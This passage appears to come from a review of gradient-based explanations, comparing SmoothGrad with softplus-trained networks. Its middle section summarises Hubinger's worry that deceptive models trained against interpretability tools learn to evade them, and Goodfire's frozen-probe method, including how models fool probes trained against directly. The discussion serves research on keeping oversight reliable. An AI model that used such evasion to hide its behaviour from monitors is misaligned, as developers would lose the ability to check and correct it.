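### Smoothing the network or the explanation

Changing the attribution method or training a smoother network can make noisy gradient maps smoother. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) compare the two in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. SmoothGrad's averaging gives the gradient of a blurred version of the network's function. If the original function changes sharply, the blurred version can behave differently, so the map may describe a function that the network does not compute.

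The alternative is to train the network with softplus instead of ReLU. The plain gradient is then smoother, so no blurred substitute is needed. Mehrpanah and colleagues measure a map's complexity by its expected frequency, which rises with the amount of fine detail. They estimate the *explanation gap*, the difference between the gradients of the original and substitute functions, by how much a method changes the expected frequency from that of the plain gradient.

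The table gives their results for an image network on Imagenette, multiplied by 10,000. Lower values are better for both measures.

| Attribution method | ReLU: complexity | ReLU: gap | Softplus: complexity | Softplus: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

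Training with softplus instead of ReLU halved the complexity of the plain gradient and made its maps smoother than SmoothGrad's maps of the ReLU network. Applying SmoothGrad to the softplus network smoothed its maps only a little further. Across four image datasets and ten random seeds, smoother activation functions consistently gave less complex gradients on average. ReLU networks usually learn faster, so Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a fixed validation accuracy for each dataset to make the networks more comparable.

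However, the explanation gap does not measure whether an attribution predicts the effect of removing a feature. It is zero for the plain gradient by definition, even when that gradient mispredicts that effect, as it does for 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 1.1.

Averaging the derivative over values from 0.6 to 1.6 gives 0.4, and multiplying by x gives a contribution of 0.44. This is closer to the true effect of 1 than the plain gradient's 0, but measured by the explanation gap, the averaging would reduce faithfulness.

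The results show that training can produce smooth maps without editing the gradient afterwards. But the softplus network is a different network from the ReLU network, so its clearer explanation does not explain the ReLU network. A smooth map can also combine several concepts in one region, so lower expected frequency does not mean the network relies on fewer concepts.

### Should interpretability be a training target?

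AI safety researchers face a broader version of this problem when they try to use interpretability tools to detect and remove unwanted behaviour. Training a model to score well on an interpretability tool may teach it to evade the tool, and developers would then have no reliable way to check the result.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* for "robust-to-training transparency", meaning tools that still give correct answers after developers train on their output. In his example, a tool finds that a model cares about gold coins, and developers add a loss that rewards the model when the tool reports that it doesn't. A robust tool would report this only if the model had stopped caring about the coins.

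Hubinger is most concerned about deceptive models, which behave well in training because they understand how it works. If developers find signs of deception and train against them, finding no signs later could mean that the deception is gone or that it has become undetectable. When he wrote the essay, he thought there had been essentially no progress on robust tools. He thought the best solution was to understand why each training update changes a model, so that developers can tell real improvements from changes that exploit a flaw in the tool. As a first step, he suggested studying what happens when researchers train on transparency measures. The shortcut study is a small experiment of this kind, though it used image classifiers rather than deceptive models.

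Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues for using them to guide training. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* explains that training examples often teach several things at once, some unwanted. For example, a language model that learns mathematics from texts written in pirate slang may also learn to talk like a pirate.

To see what a model would learn from a text, Goodfire multiplies each sparse autoencoder feature's activation by the gradient along that feature's direction and averages the result over the text. This is essentially the concept contribution applied to a training update. The company wants developers to use this information to choose what a model learns.

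Goodfire accepts that simple versions of this idea fail. If developers remove the "pirate" direction from the gradient, the model learns to represent the slang in another way. If they train directly against a probe, a small classifier that detects a behaviour from activations, the model learns to produce activations that the probe misclassifies.

Goodfire proposes running the probe on a frozen copy of the model and using the result as a reward. The model in training can then change the text the probe evaluates, but not how the frozen copy represents that text. Goodfire says this reduced hallucinations and remained effective over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. It also reports that the original probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activations. These are the company's own results, and it has a commercial interest in the approach.

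Goodfire also suggests using fast methods, such as sparse autoencoders, to guide training and reserving slower, more thorough ones for evaluation. It calls this solution hypothetical and notes that tools based on the same assumptions could fail together.

The results of Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate that risk. Training on plain gradients also improved importance mass for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, but much less consistently for occlusion. Using either SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients as the independent test would therefore have made the results look too favourable.

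Hubinger and Goodfire both recognise that training directly on an interpretability signal can make it useless. They differ mainly on how much protection is enough. Goodfire's frozen probe blocks one obvious way of cheating, but its success against hallucinations does not show that it would work against a model that deliberately hides its reasoning.

### From features to concepts

The shortcut study, the brain-scan study and saliency-guided training all constrain input features or image regions. None of them measures faithfulness before and after a penalty on the concentration of *concept* contributions.

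The closest concept methods don't fill this gap either. One of CCW-Net's losses works against concentration, and Jacobian sparse autoencoders leave the language model unchanged. A sparse output layer's contributions are exact with or without the limit on concepts.

The results for pixels may not carry over directly to concept bottlenecks with a linear output layer. There, each concept's contribution to the difference between two logits is exact, and adding the same constant to every logit does not change it. If a penalty concentrates these contributions, the decision actually depends on fewer concept variables.

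The model may still depend on just as much information if evidence about the beak leaks into the variable named "red wing". The contributions would then be concentrated and exact, but the explanation would describe the bird less accurately.
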